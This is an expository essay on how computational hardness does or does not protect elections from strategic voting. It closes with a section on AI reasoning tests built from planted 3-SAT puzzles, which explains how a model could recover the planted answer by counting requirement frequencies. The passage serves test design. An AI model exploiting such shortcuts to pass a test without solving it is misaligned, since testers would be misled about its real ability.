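If all five voters used this trick, ranking their favourite first and D second, D would get 10 points and nobody else could get more than 9. The candidate every voter likes least would win. Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the rule in the eighteenth century, knew that it invited strategic voting. He said his scheme was "only intended for honest men", according to Menton and Singh (2011) in *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions*.

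Other rules have the same weakness. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in the 1970s, and Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, state the theorem in roughly this form:

Suppose a voting rule picks a single winner from three or more candidates and allows voters to have any preferences. Then at least one of these is true: one particular voter always gets their first choice, some candidate can never win, or a voter can sometimes gain by misstating their preferences.

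Nobody wants a rule of the first two kinds, so every acceptable rule is open to manipulation when the theorem's conditions hold. Those conditions fail, for example, if the candidates are tax rates and every voter likes a rate less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The organisers can then choose the median favourite, and nobody gains by lying. But organisers can't make preferences fit this pattern. They could also draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice, which makes lying pointless but ignores all the other ballots.

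### Making the manipulation too hard to find

Voters can only use a manipulation they can find, so Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed using a voting rule that makes the winner quick to compute but a manipulation NP-hard to compute. The manipulator has to work out whether, given everyone else's ballots, any ballot would make their favourite candidate win. Trying every ballot soon becomes impractical as the number of candidates grows, since there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to rank 20 candidates.

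A sincere voter only has to write down their own preferences, so unlike an honest expert in the factoring test, they have nothing to compute and need no secret. Bartholdi and colleagues hoped that a voting rule, like a good code, could be easy to use but hard to exploit. However, the hardness doesn't remove the incentive to lie, and a voter who can't calculate the best ballot may still guess.

### An algorithm that finds the best lie

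Many common rules fail to provide this protection. Bartholdi and colleagues gave a simple procedure, a "greedy" algorithm, that settles one place on the ballot at a time and never goes back:

1. Rank the favourite first.
2. For the next place, look for a remaining candidate who could take it without catching up with the favourite.
3. If there is one, put them there and move on to the next place. If there isn't, report that no ballot will work.

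In the example, the other four ballots give A 7 points, B 9, C 8 and D 0. Voter 5 ranks A first, which brings A to 10. If a tie isn't good enough, the algorithm continues as follows:

| Place | B's total there | C's total there | D's total there | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 11 | 10 | 2 | D |
| Third | 10 | 9 | | C |
| Last | 9 | | | B |

The result is A, D, C, B, the only ballot that makes A win outright. The more obvious lie, moving B to the bottom and keeping the others in order, would have left A and C tied.

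Under the Borda rule, the algorithm always finds a ballot that makes A win if one exists. Suppose it stops because every remaining candidate would catch A if put in the next place. On any complete ballot, one of these candidates ranks above the others. That candidate is at least as high as the place where the algorithm stopped, so they get at least as many points as they would there and catch A. Therefore no ballot can make A win. With 20 candidates, the algorithm needs at most 190 checks, while there are about 10¹⁷ ballots with A on top.

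The same argument works for any rule that gives each candidate a score, elects the one with the highest, and never lowers a candidate's score when a voter ranks more candidates below them. Bartholdi and colleagues list several well-known rules of this type:

- Plurality counts only first choices.
- Copeland's rule holds a head-to-head contest between every two candidates, which the one whom more voters prefer wins. A candidate's score is their wins minus their losses.
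- Maximin scores each candidate by the number of voters who support them in their worst head-to-head contest.

Combining such rules doesn't make manipulation hard. For example, a rule that added a third of the Borda score, a fifth of the Copeland score and two sevenths of the maximin score would still be easy to manipulate.

### Where the greedy algorithm fails

A small change to Copeland's rule makes the algorithm fail. Second-order Copeland breaks ties for first place by choosing the candidate whose defeated opponents have the highest total Copeland score. Chess federations have used similar tie-breaks.

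Suppose a voter has ranked A first and still has to order X and Y, who are tied head-to-head. Ranking X above Y gives X a win, which improves the tie-break total of everyone who has beaten X. The voter can't tell whether a candidate is safe in a certain place without knowing the rest of the ballot, so filling in the ballot one place at a time no longer works.

Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a manipulation under this rule is NP-hard by turning a logic puzzle into an election. The favourite, A, is tied for first place with several rivals but leads each of them by three points on the tie-break. The voter's ballot can affect only the tied contests between certain pairs of minor candidates, such as P and P′. Each rival has beaten three of these minor candidates and gains a tie-break point whenever one of them wins, so a rival draws level with A if all three win.

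| Rival | Minor candidates this rival has beaten |
|---|---|
| 1 | P, Q, R |
| 2 | P, Q′, R′ |
| 3 | P′, Q, R′ |
| 4 | P′, Q′, R |

The voter has to choose a winner in each pair so that every rival has at least one loser in their row. Ranking P above P′, Q above Q′ and R′ above R works. Three pairs give only eight combinations to try, but a hundred pairs give 2¹⁰⁰. The general puzzle is NP-hard, like finding answers that satisfy a questionnaire's list of conditions. A fast way to manipulate every second-order Copeland election would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

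The construction needs many extra candidates to produce the required scores. Even the puzzle in the table becomes an election with 132 candidates and more than 17,000 voters.

### Single transferable vote

A voting rule that is hard to manipulate only because of its tie-break gives little protection in elections that rarely end in ties. Single transferable vote (STV) is a more practical option. When STV fills a single seat and no candidate has a majority, the candidate with the fewest first choices is eliminated and each of those ballots moves to the voter's next choice. This repeats until someone has a majority. Ireland elects its president this way, as Walsh (2010) notes in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*.

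Under the single transferable vote (STV), ranking a voter's favourite candidate first can be a mistake. Suppose seven voters rank A first, five rank B first and A second, and five rank C first and B second. One more voter wants A to win, and C drops out if B and C tie for last place. If that voter ranks A first, C drops out, its votes go to B, and B beats A by ten votes to eight. If the voter ranks C first instead, B drops out, its votes go to A, and A wins by twelve votes to six.

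- If the last voter ranks A first, B and C tie with five votes each. C drops out, C's ballots go to B, and B beats A by 10 to 8.
- If the last voter ranks C first, B drops out with five votes. B's ballots go to A, and A beats C by 12 to 6.

The greedy algorithm starts by putting A first, so it would wrongly report that A can't win. With three candidates, a voter can try all six rankings, but in a larger election each elimination changes who drops out next. John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that finding a ballot that makes a chosen candidate win under STV is NP-hard, even for a single voter.

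Menton and Singh set out the proof, which uses the exact cover problem. The task in that problem is to choose from a list of groups of three so that every item in a collection is included exactly once. In the election, the favourite has one more vote than the main rival and can win only if the rival is eliminated early. Each item becomes a candidate who is one vote behind the rival. If one of these candidates is eliminated, their ballots go to the rival, so the manipulator must keep them all in the race.

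An item's candidate survives if they gain two votes when the candidate for a group containing that item drops out before them. The top places on the manipulator's ballot determine which groups' candidates drop out early. Another candidate, who also has to survive, prevents the manipulator from choosing too many groups. The manipulator's favourite wins only if the chosen groups form an exact cover.

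Bartholdi and Orlin, quoted by Walsh, described STV as apparently the only voting rule in use with this resistance. Researchers have since proved that several other rules have it too, including two that repeatedly eliminate candidates with low Borda scores. Conitzer and Walsh observe that rules with several rounds of elimination tend to be harder to manipulate than rules with one.

### Coalitions and weighted votes

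A single vote rarely decides a large election, so manipulators may need to work together, which can be much harder than acting alone. The Borda rule is easy for one voter to manipulate, but two research groups proved in 2011 that the problem is NP-hard for two voters. Each rival can gain only a limited number of points from the two ballots before catching the manipulators' preferred candidate. In the hardest cases, the manipulators have to find two rankings that give every rival exactly its limit.

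These results hold only when the number of candidates can grow. With only a few candidates, even a large coalition can try every combination of ballots, because it doesn't matter which member casts which ballot. Three candidates can be ranked in six ways, and a coalition of 100 voters can divide itself among those rankings in about 97 million ways, few enough for a computer to check.

This shortcut fails if votes have different weights, as they do at shareholder meetings. Conitzer and Walsh illustrate the problem with the veto rule, under which each voter names one candidate to reject and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. Suppose an outsider with 31 votes has vetoed A, and nobody has yet vetoed B or C. Five shareholders with 6, 10, 12, 16 and 20 votes want A to win. They need at least 32 vetoes against each of B and C. They have exactly 64 votes, so they must split into two groups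 of equal weight, with 12 and 20 votes in one and 6, 10 and 16 in the other. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split equally is NP-hard.

Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang, in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, worked out how many candidates an election needs before manipulation by a coalition of weighted voters becomes NP-hard. It takes three candidates under Borda, veto and STV, four under Copeland and maximin, and seven in a knockout tournament whose draw is randomised after the vote. Manipulation under plurality never becomes hard, because the coalition's members can all vote for the candidate they want to win.

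Equal splitting is hard only when the weights are very large. If fifty shareholders have up to 10,000 votes each, a computer can add the shareholders one at a time and list every vote total that some group could reach. There are at most 500,000 such totals, so this takes little time.

Stopping a candidate is also often easier than electing one. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*, show that under Borda, Copeland and maximin, a weighted coalition can test each possible replacement in turn. All its members rank the replacement first and the candidate they oppose last. If this doesn't stop the candidate for any replacement, no other way of voting will. Under STV, even stopping a candidate is NP-hard.

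### Adding hardness on purpose

In *Universal Voting Protocol Tweaks to Make Manipulation Hard*, Conitzer and Sandholm propose adding a preround to easily manipulated voting rules, so organisers can keep a rule they like. The preround pairs off the candidates and eliminates the loser of each head-to-head contest. The usual rule then chooses among the survivors, using the same ballots. A candidate who would beat every other candidate head-to-head always survives the preround.

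The difficulty depends on when the organisers announce the pairs.

If the organisers announce the pairings before the vote, manipulation becomes NP-hard even under plurality, for a reason similar to that for second-order Copeland. One ballot may decide many tied contests, and the manipulator's favourite may win only if the right combination of opponents survives.

If the organisers draw the pairs at random after the vote, the manipulator has to know the favourite's chance of winning with a given ballot. Calculating this chance exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. But in the elections that Conitzer and Sandholm construct for this proof, the manipulator's ballot doesn't affect the favourite's chance, so the proof doesn't show that a profitable lie is hard to find.

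The third option is to alternate between drawing pairs and asking voters about pairs already drawn. The manipulator then has to plan for every possible draw, much as a Hex player has to plan for every reply. This makes manipulation PSPACE-hard, but it also makes the election more complicated because voters have to answer questions in stages.

| Rule | Manipulator | Number of candidates | Finding a manipulation |
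|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda, Copeland, maximin | One voter | Growing | Polynomial time |
| Borda | Two voters | Growing | NP-hard |
| Second-order Copeland, STV | One voter | Growing | NP-hard |
| Any rule with a quick count | Coalition with equal votes | Fixed | Polynomial time |
| Borda, veto, STV | Weighted coalition | Three or more | NP-hard |
| Copeland, maximin | Weighted coalition | Four or more | NP-hard |
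| Plurality with a preround, pairs announced before voting | One voter | Growing | NP-hard |
| Plurality with a preround, pairs drawn after voting | One voter | Growing | #P-hard |
| Plurality with a preround, pairs drawn during voting | One voter | Growing | PSPACE-hard |

### What the hardness results assume

Most of these results deliberately assume that the manipulator knows every other ballot, although real voters have opinion polls at best. Endriss (2009) explains in *Computational Social Choice* that a rule is all the more reassuring if it is hard to manipulate even with this knowledge. Conitzer and colleagues add that full knowledge is a special case of partial knowledge, so the general problem of manipulating with partial knowledge is at least as hard. They also prove that a single voter with an ordinary vote and few candidates can face an NP-hard problem when unsure how the others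 will vote.

A more serious limitation is that the hardness depends on the number of candidates or the size of the weights growing. Conitzer and colleagues give an algorithm for a single STV manipulator whose running time grows roughly as *n* × 1.62ᵐ, for *n* voters and *m* candidates. It relies on the fact that the manipulator's ballot matters in a given round only if it saves the candidate who would otherwise drop out, and that the ballot then stays with that candidate until they do drop out. With 1,000 voters and 20 candidates, this is about 15 million steps, which a computer can run quickly. Conitzer and colleagues were particularly concerned about elections among software agents, where an expert could write such a program once and copy it to many voters.

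NP-hardness describes only the worst case. Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged that real elections might be small or regular enough to be easy to manipulate, and that good shortcuts might exist. They replied that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is also a worst-case result, since it doesn't establish how many elections can be manipulated. But this doesn't strengthen the protection. In nearly all the STV elections that Walsh later simulated, a computer could easily find a manipulation or prove that there was none.

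## Why are typical elections easy to manipulate all the same?

Organisers need most elections to be hard to manipulate, or at least most of those that somebody could manipulate, and worst-case hardness doesn't guarantee this. In 2006, Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate* that no voting rule can guarantee this if it has two properties that ordinary rules usually have. Other researchers then worked out how often strategic votes succeed and how long a computer takes to find them.

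### Finding two winners

Conitzer and Sandholm give the manipulators a demanding task, which is to find every candidate they can elect and the ballots that elect each one. An election is manipulable if there are at least two such candidates. Their algorithm, Find-Two-Winners, works with any voting rule and only needs a way to count the votes:

1. Fill in the manipulators' ballots in any way and count the votes. Call the winner X.
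2. Pick another candidate, Y. Rank Y first and X last on every manipulator's ballot, and count again.
3. If anyone other than X wins, report both winners and the ballots that elected them. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with the next candidate.
4. If X wins every time, report only X.

With 20 candidates, the algorithm needs at most 20 counts. It always succeeds in elections that meet two conditions:

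- The manipulators can elect either of exactly two candidates.
- The election is weakly monotone. This means that for any two candidates X and Y, if the manipulators have some way to elect Y, then X doesn't win when they all rank Y first and X last.

To prove that the algorithm works, suppose the manipulators can elect only X or Y, and X wins the first count. If the algorithm reaches the ballots that rank Y first and X last, X loses by weak monotonicity, so Y wins. If it stops earlier, it has found a winner other than X, who must be Y.

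The algorithm sometimes succeeds even when the second condition fails. In the earlier STV example, the last voter could elect A or B, but ranking A first and B last still elected B. Find-Two-Winners would then try ranking C first and B last, which elects A.

Elections with three possible winners can be much harder to manipulate. The five shareholders who had to divide 64 vetoes equally faced such an election, since they could also have elected B by all vetoing C, or C by all vetoing B. Conitzer and Sandholm note that an algorithm that handled every weakly monotone election with up to three possible winners would solve an NP-hard problem.

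Their impossibility result follows directly. If at least 90% of the manipulable elections under some rule meet both conditions, and the votes are quick to count, then Find-Two-Winners solves at least 90% of them. The same holds for any other percentage and any distribution of votes.

### How often ordinary rules meet the conditions

Most of the common voting rules are weakly monotone in every election, because moving a candidate up a ballot never hurts that candidate. STV violates weak monotonicity, but only in some elections.

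The other condition usually holds because near-ties among three candidates are much rarer than near-ties between two. If votes are random, the chance that the top two candidates are nearly tied shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of voters, while the chance that the top three are nearly tied shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. With a hundred times as many voters, two-way near-ties become about ten times rarer and three-way near-ties about a hundred times rarer.

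Conitzer and Sandholm checked this by simulating elections with the Marquis de Condorcet's model, in which the candidates have a true order of merit and each voter ranks any pair correctly with probability *p*. For each setting, they drew 1,000 manipulable elections and calculated a lower bound on how many met the conditions.

- With three candidates, one manipulator and *p* = 0.6, the share approached 100% for every rule as the number of other voters grew.
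- With *p* = 0.5, which makes the votes completely random, the share approached 100% or at least exceeded 70% for every common rule.
- With five manipulators, the share was lower in small elections, where a coalition can often elect anyone, but otherwise similar.
- With five candidates, the share approached 100% for every rule except STV. The bound for STV was very cautious, because it assumed more than two possible winners whenever the manipulators could change who dropped out in two different rounds.

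These elections are too small to provide much evidence about hardness, because a single voter ranking three candidates can try all six orders. Procaccia and Rosenschein, in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, also object that the simulations used only one family of distributions and very few manipulators and candidates. The argument about close races applies to larger elections, but it isn't a proof.

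### A rule that would be hard to manipulate

In a footnote, Conitzer and Sandholm describe a rule that their result doesn't cover, though they call it "not a very satisfactory voting rule". It counts a ballot only if part of the ballot encodes the solution to a hard factoring problem. Sincere voters would have to factor the same number as manipulators, so neither group could get its ballots counted.

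A voting rule needs structure for its ballots to mean anything. A ballot is supposed to express support, so ranking a candidate higher should normally help that candidate. A manipulator can use this structure to look for a profitable lie by putting the candidate they want at the top and the likely winner at the bottom. Cryptographers look for problems without such helpful structure, such as factoring, where a wrong guess usually gives no hint of a better one.

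Conitzer and Sandholm also consider less absurd ways out:

- **Electing weak candidates occasionally.** The organisers could draw two candidates at random and elect whichever of them more voters prefer. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule, but with ten candidates, someone who would beat every other candidate head-to-head wins only 20% of the time.
- **Removing the voter's stake.** The organisers could banish every voter whose ballot could have changed the result, so that these voters no longer care who won. In some elections they would have to banish more than half the electorate.
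- **Using a rule that is hard to count.** Find-Two-Winners has to count votes repeatedly, so slow counting would hinder it. But organisers need a program that counts quickly in practice, and manipulators could use the same program.

### Coalitions that split their votes greedily

Even when a coalition has to divide its votes, a simple method usually works if there are few candidates. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Junta Distributions and the Average-Case Complexity of Manipulating Elections*, studied a greedy algorithm for rules such as Borda and veto. The manipulators fill in their ballots one after another. Each ranks the coalition's favourite first, then the rivals from lowest to highest score so far. Under the veto rule, each manipulator therefore vetoes the rival with the fewest vetoes.

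The shareholders in the earlier example have 6, 10, 12, 16 and 20 votes. If they vote in that order, the greedy algorithm gives B 38 vetoes and C 26. The outsider has cast 31 vetoes against A, so C wins, although an equal split of 32 each would have elected A. The algorithm fails only because the outsider's 31 votes are almost exactly half of the coalition's 64. If the outsider had 25 votes or fewer, the greedy split would have elected A, and with 32 or more, no split would have.

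The general proof uses the same idea. The range of scores where the algorithm can fail is about as wide as one manipulator's influence, and it becomes a smaller part of the whole as the coalition grows. Procaccia and Rosenschein randomly draw each manipulator's weight from between 0 and 1, and each rival's starting score from the range where the result is in doubt. With three candidates and *k* manipulators, their proof limits the chance of a wrong answer to about 4/*k*, or 0.4% for a coalition of 1,000.

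Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010), in *AI's War on Manipulation*, report a sharper result for the Borda rule. If a coalition could elect its favourite but the greedy algorithm fails to find the votes that would do it, the algorithm would succeed if the coalition had one more member.

### Are the test elections hard enough?

An algorithm can succeed on nearly all elections in a simulation because the simulation contains hardly any hard ones. Procaccia and Rosenschein tried to rule this out by concentrating on difficult elections. They hoped that an algorithm that usually succeeded on these would also succeed on most other reasonable distributions. They called such a distribution a junta, because a few powerful instances represent all the others, and they required five properties:

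1. **Hardness.** Manipulation is still NP-hard if we consider only elections that the distribution can produce.
2. **Balance.** An algorithm that always answers "yes", or always answers "no", is often wrong.
3. **Dichotomy.** Every election that can occur has at least some minimum probability, which may be exponentially small.
4. **Symmetry.** The distribution treats all the favourite's rivals alike.
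5. **Refinement.** The coalition can't win by having all its members cast the same ballot.

In *Frequency of Correctness versus Average Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas*, Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008) showed that the first three properties guarantee very little. Their example uses the NP-hard problem of finding yes/no answers that satisfy a list of conditions. It gives nearly half the probability to one list that obviously can be satisfied, nearly half to one that obviously can't, and the tiny remainder to all other lists. This distribution has the first three properties, but an algorithm that recognises only the two obvious lists is almost always right. The same construction works for the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

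Erdélyi and colleagues stress that they haven't refuted the result about elections, which uses all five properties and a much more even distribution. But their example gives reason to doubt that success on a junta distribution implies success elsewhere, so greedy manipulation needs separate evidence for each distribution. Procaccia and Rosenschein prove that their algorithm also usually succeeds when votes are uniformly random, unless the coalition's size is close to the square root of the number of other voters.

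### How large a coalition has to be

The square root matters because it measures how far random votes typically drift from an even split. Suppose 10,000 voters each toss a fair coin to choose between two leading candidates. The gap between the candidates is typically about √10,000 = 100 votes. The chance that a coalition can decide which of them wins depends on its size:

| Coalition | Chance that it can decide the winner |
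|---|---|
| 10 | About 8% |
| 100 | About 68% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% |

Procaccia and Rosenschein studied rules that award points for each place on the ballot, such as plurality, Borda and veto, with a fixed number of candidates. They proved that a coalition much smaller than √*n*, where *n* is the number of other voters, can almost never change the result. This holds as long as people vote independently and with some randomness.

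If the coalition is much larger than √*n*, but still a small part of the electorate, the outcome depends on the candidates' expected scores. When several candidates tie for the highest expected score, the coalition can almost always elect any of them. When one candidate is ahead, that candidate almost always wins whatever the coalition does. The result for these larger coalitions also requires that all the other votes come from the same distribution. In either case, a manipulator who knows the distribution can usually tell who can win without searching through any ballots. Faliszewski and Procaccia note that Lirong Xia and Conitzer extended these results to a much larger class of rules, including Copeland and STV.

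The theorem doesn't cover coalitions of about √*n* members, where Procaccia and Rosenschein thought hard elections were most likely to occur, if they existed at all. In *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) proved that for coalitions of size *c*√*n*, the chance of a successful manipulation rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as *c* increases. In many NP-hard problems, by contrast, the chance that a solution exists changes abruptly at some point, and the hardest instances cluster there. The smooth rise suggests that these elections may not be very hard to manipulate, but it doesn't prove it.

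### Walsh's simulated elections

Many of these theorems describe what happens as elections grow without limit, so we may learn little from them about elections of realistic size. In *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, Walsh (2010) argues for experiments, both for this reason and because theorems often assume simple distributions of votes. He tested veto with weighted votes and STV with unweighted votes.

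**Veto.** Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, simulated elections with three candidates and randomly weighted votes, using 10,000 elections for each combination of settings. The chance that a coalition of *k* voters could elect its favourite closely followed the formula

1 − (2/3) × e^(−*k*/√*n*).

With no manipulators, the favourite wins a third of the time. A coalition of √*n* voters raises this to about 75%, and a coalition three times that size raises it to about 97%. A standard algorithm for dividing numbers into equal groups settled every election with very little searching, even when the coalition had about √*n* members.

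Walsh explains this with a rough calculation. Once a coalition is large enough to affect the result, random differences between the candidates' scores are usually so large that the coalition either wins easily or has no chance. The share of hard elections shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(√*k* × 2ᵏ). Checking every possible split takes about 2ᵏ steps, so the hard elections should add very little to the average running time.

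He did find a way to produce hard elections. Everyone outside the coalition vetoes its favourite, and the coalition has exactly twice as many votes as everyone else combined, so it can win only by splitting its votes exactly in half. The search time rose sharply when the largest voting weights had about as many binary digits as the coalition had members. But adding one voter who chose at random, with a weight similar to a manipulator's, made these elections easy again.

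Walsh tested whether a single voter could get a randomly chosen candidate elected under the single transferable vote (STV). He ran 1,000 elections at each size tested, with up to 128 candidates and 128 other voters. His program improved on an algorithm by Conitzer and colleagues. That algorithm's worst-case running time grows by 62% with each extra candidate, which would multiply the work by more than 10²⁶ for 128 candidates. With random votes and a fixed number of voters, Walsh found that the search grew by only about 0.8% per candidate.

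The search grew faster when the numbers of voters and candidates increased together. The table shows averages for elections with equal numbers of each.

| Candidates and voters | Steps in the search | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 55 | 0.09 seconds |
| 64 | 963 | 3 seconds |
| 128 | 159,221 | About 3 minutes |

Doubling the election size from 64 to 128 made the search 165 times as large, so elections much larger than that might still be hard to manipulate. But few elections have 128 candidates, and Walsh used an ordinary desktop computer from the 2000s. In the largest elections, a single voter had very little chance of changing the result.

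Real voters often agree with one another, so Walsh also simulated correlated votes. In one version, the second voter had a 50% chance of copying the first, and later voters tended to repeat earlier ballots. The search then grew by only 0.1% with each added candidate. He also sampled two sets of real votes, one from ten teams of scientists who ranked 32 trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft, and one from a university hiring committee. Both gave similar results. These sets were small, so he reused ballots and duplicated candidates to create larger elections.

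Nearly all of the millions of elections in the STV study were easy for this program, but simpler methods might not do as well. Walsh cites a study by Coleman and Teague in which a simple greedy method failed to manipulate most random STV elections.

### How often a random lie succeeds

Other results concern how often a voter would gain by casting a randomly chosen false ballot. If this happens reasonably often under every acceptable rule, a manipulator could succeed just by trying enough ballots. The theorems assume that every voter's true ranking is uniformly random. They use a number ε to measure how far a rule is from any unacceptable rule, such as one that lets a single voter always decide the winner. If ε is 0.1, making the rule unacceptable would require changing the winner in at least 10% of all possible elections.

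In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) studied elections with three candidates. They considered each voter's probability of getting a result they prefer by replacing their true ranking with a random one. They proved that the sum of these probabilities over all voters is at least *C*ε⁶, where *C* is a positive constant. If the rule is neutral, meaning that it treats all candidates alike, the sum is at least *C′*ε². In that case, at least one voter succeeds with probability at least *C′*ε²/*n*, where *n* is now the total number of voters.

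Their proof has three steps:

1. If random lies rarely succeed, the choice between A and B hardly depends on where voters rank C.
2. The rule can then serve as the basis for a method that compares the candidates in pairs and rarely goes round in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A.
3. By a quantitative version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, such a method must be close to a dictatorship or nearly always put the same candidate at the top or bottom. The original rule is then close to unacceptable as well.

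The theorem shows that opportunities to manipulate are fairly common with three candidates. It doesn't show how hard they are to find, because a voter with only three candidates to rank can try every ranking. A result about computational difficulty has to cover a growing number of candidates.

Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved such a result for neutral rules, which treat all candidates alike, with four or more candidates. They pick a voter at random and shuffle four adjacent candidates on that voter's ballot. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, extended the result to rules that aren't neutral. This matters because many real rules aren't neutral. For instance, if two voters disagree about two candidates, no rule can pick a winner while treating both the voters and the candidates alike.

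| Result | Rules covered | What has a lower bound | Lower bound for *n* voters and *m* candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | Three candidates | Chance that a random ballot succeeds, added over all voters | *C*ε⁶, or *C′*ε² if neutral |
| Isaksson and colleagues | Four or more candidates, neutral | Chance that a random voter gains from a random shuffle of four candidates | ε²/(10⁹*n*⁴*m*³⁴) |
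| Mossel and Rácz | Three or more candidates | Share of elections that some voter can manipulate | ε¹⁵/(10³⁹*n*⁶⁷*m*¹⁶⁶) |

These bounds are polynomial, so they shrink much more slowly than an exponential as elections grow, but they are still very small. For 1,000 voters and 20 candidates, the bound by Isaksson and colleagues guarantees success only about once in 10⁶⁵ attempts, even if ε were as high as 1. Trying all 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings of the candidates would take far fewer attempts.

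For ten voters and three candidates, the bound by Mossel and Rácz is much weaker than the original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The bound guarantees only that at least one election in 10¹⁸⁵ is manipulable. The theorem guarantees at least one in about 60 million, which is the number of ways ten voters can rank three candidates.

The true frequencies are probably far higher. Mossel and Rácz say their bounds are not tight and they didn't try to optimise them. Under plurality, the share of manipulable elections shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n*. Still, the theorems don't show that an algorithm can find a manipulation in most manipulable elections. A rule could satisfy them even if nearly all its manipulable elections were hard, as long as a small fraction were easy. Isaksson and colleagues therefore conclude only that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely".

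### Replies in defence of hardness

**An algorithm can be fast on nearly every election and still have a long average running time.** If it takes a moment on most elections but 10³⁰ steps on one in 10,000, its average is about 10²⁶ steps. Computer scientists treat these as separate standards. Bogdanov and Trevisan, for example, use the term "heuristic algorithm" for one that may give wrong answers on a small share of inputs. Erdélyi and colleagues proved that any problem with an algorithm that is fast on average, for uniformly random inputs, also has a fast algorithm that nearly always gives an answer guaranteed to be correct. Some problems have the second kind of algorithm but not the first.

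Their counterexample is a version of the halting problem in which only strings of zeros can have the answer "yes". There is one such string of each length, so an algorithm that gives up on strings of zeros and answers "no" to everything else is nearly always right, even though no algorithm solves the whole problem. The greedy algorithm for coalitions is only shown to succeed frequently, so this distinction applies to it. It matters less for Walsh's STV results, because his program always gives a correct answer and he measured its average running time. The distinction also does little to protect organisers, since a manipulator who succeeds in most elections can give up on the rest.

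One successful manipulator is enough to change a result, and Mossel and Rácz note that when a plurality election is manipulable at all, a substantial share of its voters can typically manipulate it individually. If that weren't so, hardness might still protect an election from most of its voters, because, as Friedgut and colleagues point out, a random lie by a random voter could succeed reasonably often even if most voters had no profitable lie they could find.

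**Real votes are not uniformly random.** Friedgut and colleagues acknowledge that no impossibility result can cover every distribution of votes, because some distributions produce only elections that nobody can manipulate. In 2010, Faliszewski and Procaccia still considered it an open question whether some reasonable rule is usually hard to manipulate, because votes in most real settings are far from random.

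However, structure doesn't necessarily make manipulation harder. In Walsh's experiments, it was easier to find a manipulation, or prove that none existed, when votes were correlated than when they were random. His hard veto elections had to be almost perfectly balanced, and one random voter could upset that balance. Conitzer and Sandholm add that organisers usually can't control how people vote, so even if somebody found a distribution that made manipulation hard, the organisers couldn't make voters follow it.

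## Can problems that are hard to solve and easy to check make AI tests impossible to fake?

People who test AI models can choose hard cases, unlike the organisers of an election. Several research groups have built reasoning tests on this idea. A program generates new puzzles of a kind that is hard to solve and easy to check, the model submits solutions, and another program checks them.

### Building a puzzle around its answer

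The tester needs puzzles that are known to have a solution. If a model doesn't solve a randomly generated puzzle, the tester can't tell whether it missed a solution or none exists. One remedy, which researchers call planting, is to choose the solution first and build the puzzle around it, just as someone who multiplies two primes already knows the factors of the result.

A common choice is 3-SAT, an NP-hard puzzle that asks for yes/no answers satisfying a list of conditions. Each condition names three answers and holds if at least one of them is as required. Suppose the tester plants the solution A yes, B no, C no, D yes. The tester repeatedly draws three letters and a random requirement for each, and discards any condition that the planted solution would break. Six conditions might survive:

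| Condition | Holds if at least one of these is true |
|---|---|
| 1 | A yes, B yes, C no |
| 2 | A no, B no, D yes |
| 3 | A yes, C yes, D no |
| 4 | B no, C no, D no |
| 5 | A yes, B no, D yes |
| 6 | B yes, C no, D yes |

The tester gives the model only the conditions and can check its answers in one pass down the list. But the model can find the planted solution by choosing the more common value for each letter. The conditions call for A to be yes three times and no once, B to be no three times and yes twice, C to be no three times and yes once, and D to be yes three times and no twice.

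There are eight ways to set the requirements for three letters, and the planted solution breaks only the one that is wrong about all three. In four of the other seven (57%), the requirement for any given letter matches the planted solution. If a puzzle has a hundred conditions per letter, choosing the value required most often for each letter gets about 99% of the letters right.

Random 3-SAT puzzles are hardest at about 4.26 conditions per letter, the ratio *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) uses to test language models. With far fewer conditions, nearly every puzzle has a solution, and with far more, nearly none does. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) therefore warns that guessing whether a puzzle has a solution becomes trivial outside a narrow band. At 4.26, counting gets only about 70% of a planted puzzle's letters right, but that is still a useful start. *Hiding Satisfying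 Assignments* (Achlioptas, Jia and Moore, 2004) tested local search, which starts from some set of answers and repeatedly changes one that appears in a broken condition. Local search solved planted puzzles much more easily than ordinary random ones of the same size and density.

One remedy is to plant two opposite solutions, so that each requirement is equally likely to agree with either one. Jia, Moore and Strain report in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* that a local search program called WalkSAT still solves these puzzles in polynomial time. They instead plant one solution and make a condition rarer the more of its requirements the solution meets. If the solution meets *t* of them, the condition gets a weight of *q*ᵗ. When *q* is about 0.62, the requirements no longer favor the solution, and when *q* is smaller, most of them point away from it.

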